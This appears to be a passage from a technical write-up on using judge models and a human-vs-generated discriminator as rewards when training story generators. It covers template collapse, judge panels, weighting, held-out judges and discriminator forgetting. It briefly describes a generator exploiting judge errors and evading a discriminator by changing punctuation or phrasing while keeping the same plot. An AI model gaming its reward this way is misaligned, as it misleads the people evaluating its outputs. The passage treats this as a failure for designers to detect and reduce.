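Lost outputs may be recoverable in other ways. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. Training had suppressed the answers without erasing them. A generator that has stopped writing farces might likewise write one if the prompt asks for it. A designer could add such prompts at the start of each phase so that the new judge has some farces to compare.

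Long phases could be useful if the designer saves a checkpoint at the end of each one. Stories drawn from all the saved models would include each judge's favorite, much as naming the judge in the prompt does. The last checkpoint alone would mostly reflect the last judge's preferences.

### Judges that learn during the run

One way to update a judge during training is to collect new human labels for the generator's current outputs and retrain the judge on them. This should correct errors that the generator has begun to exploit. But if readers still prefer forgiveness 60% of the time, a more accurate judge will reward it just as consistently.

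A judge can also change because it shares weights with the generator. Rentschler and Roberts compared an evaluator that changed along with the generator to a copy frozen at the start of the run, and accuracy differed little. The long run in which accuracy collapsed used the changing evaluator. A judge that changes without gaining new information about quality is evidently no safer than a fixed one.

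The discriminator that Damani and colleagues train to tell human stories from generated ones is different, because its reward depends on how common a feature has become. Suppose it sees equal numbers of human and generated stories, and a template makes up a fraction $h$ of the human stories and $g$ of the generated ones. If it knows only the template, the best estimate of the probability that a story is human is

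$$D = \frac{h}{h+g}$$

If forgiveness accounts for 15% of human stories and 60% of generated ones, a forgiveness story gets a reward of 0.20. If farces are 5% of human stories and 1% of generated ones, a farce gets 0.83. Both rewards are 0.5 when the generator uses each template as often as people do.

Adding such a reward to a fixed judge's reward limits how far the judge can narrow the output. Suppose human writers split evenly between two templates and the judge gives one of them an advantage of 0.1. With the judge's reward alone and no KL penalty, the generator would learn to use the favored template 100% of the time. With $D$ added at equal weight, the rewards balance when the generator uses the favored template about 60% of the time.

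This calculation assumes an ideal discriminator that is always up to date. A real one may detect generated stories by their punctuation or overused phrases, and the generator can then avoid detection by changing those while keeping the same plot. The target is also only as varied as the human stories in the training data.

A discriminator that learns only from recent outputs can also forget what it learned earlier. Suppose it learns that windows are a sign of machine writing, and the generator switches to train stations. After several updates without windows, the discriminator may no longer penalize them, and the generator can go back. Keeping some earlier outputs in the discriminator's training data should reduce this forgetting. An evaluator can look for such cycles by scoring stories from much earlier checkpoints with the current discriminator and by comparing template shares over the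 whole run.

### Choosing the judges

Before a run, the designer should measure each candidate judge's win rate for each template, as with a single judge. The stories should all be competent, because most comparisons during training will be between good stories, and judges that disagree only about garbled text add little. The table shows two possible panels for the ten-template contest at $\beta = 0.02$. Each comparison uses one judge drawn at random, and the other nine templates are assumed to be evenly matched.

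| Win rates for forgiveness under three judges | Average | Predicted final share |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, 60%, 58% | 60% | 94% |
| 62%, 49%, 45% | 52% | 23% |

The first panel gives almost no protection, even though its judges may often disagree about individual pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise. Showing each judge the same pairs again with slightly reworded instructions reveals how often it disagrees with itself. Two judges differ in taste only to the extent that they disagree with each other more often than they disagree with themselves.

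A designer can also weight the judges so that a favored template no longer has an advantage on average. Suppose forgiveness wins 62% of comparisons under one judge and 45% under another. Using the first judge for 5 of every 17 comparisons and the second for the other 12 brings the average to 50%. A few judges can't balance ten templates at once, though, and a judge shouldn't get a large weight merely because its bias offsets another judge's. It should first reliably prefer competent stories to broken ones.

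If all the candidates favor forgiveness, only evidence from outside the panel, ideally human comparisons, can show whether readers do too. A judge kept out of training is a cheaper check, but it may share the panel's bias, as the five judges of capitals did. The choice of that judge can also matter a lot for open-ended text. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

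The held-out judge should play no part in choosing the panel. It loses some independence if the designer repeatedly uses it to pick checkpoints or settings, because those choices will gradually favor outputs it scores highly. The designer can avoid this by using one held-out judge for these decisions and another for a single final evaluation.

Averaging three judges' verdicts or taking a vote among them requires three times as many comparisons as using one judge. Drawing one of the three at random requires no more comparisons than using a single judge, though all three must be available throughout. With the same number of comparisons as a vote, random drawing could therefore cover 24 stories per prompt rather than eight. A farce that the generator writes 2% of the time would then appear in 38% of groups instead of 15%.
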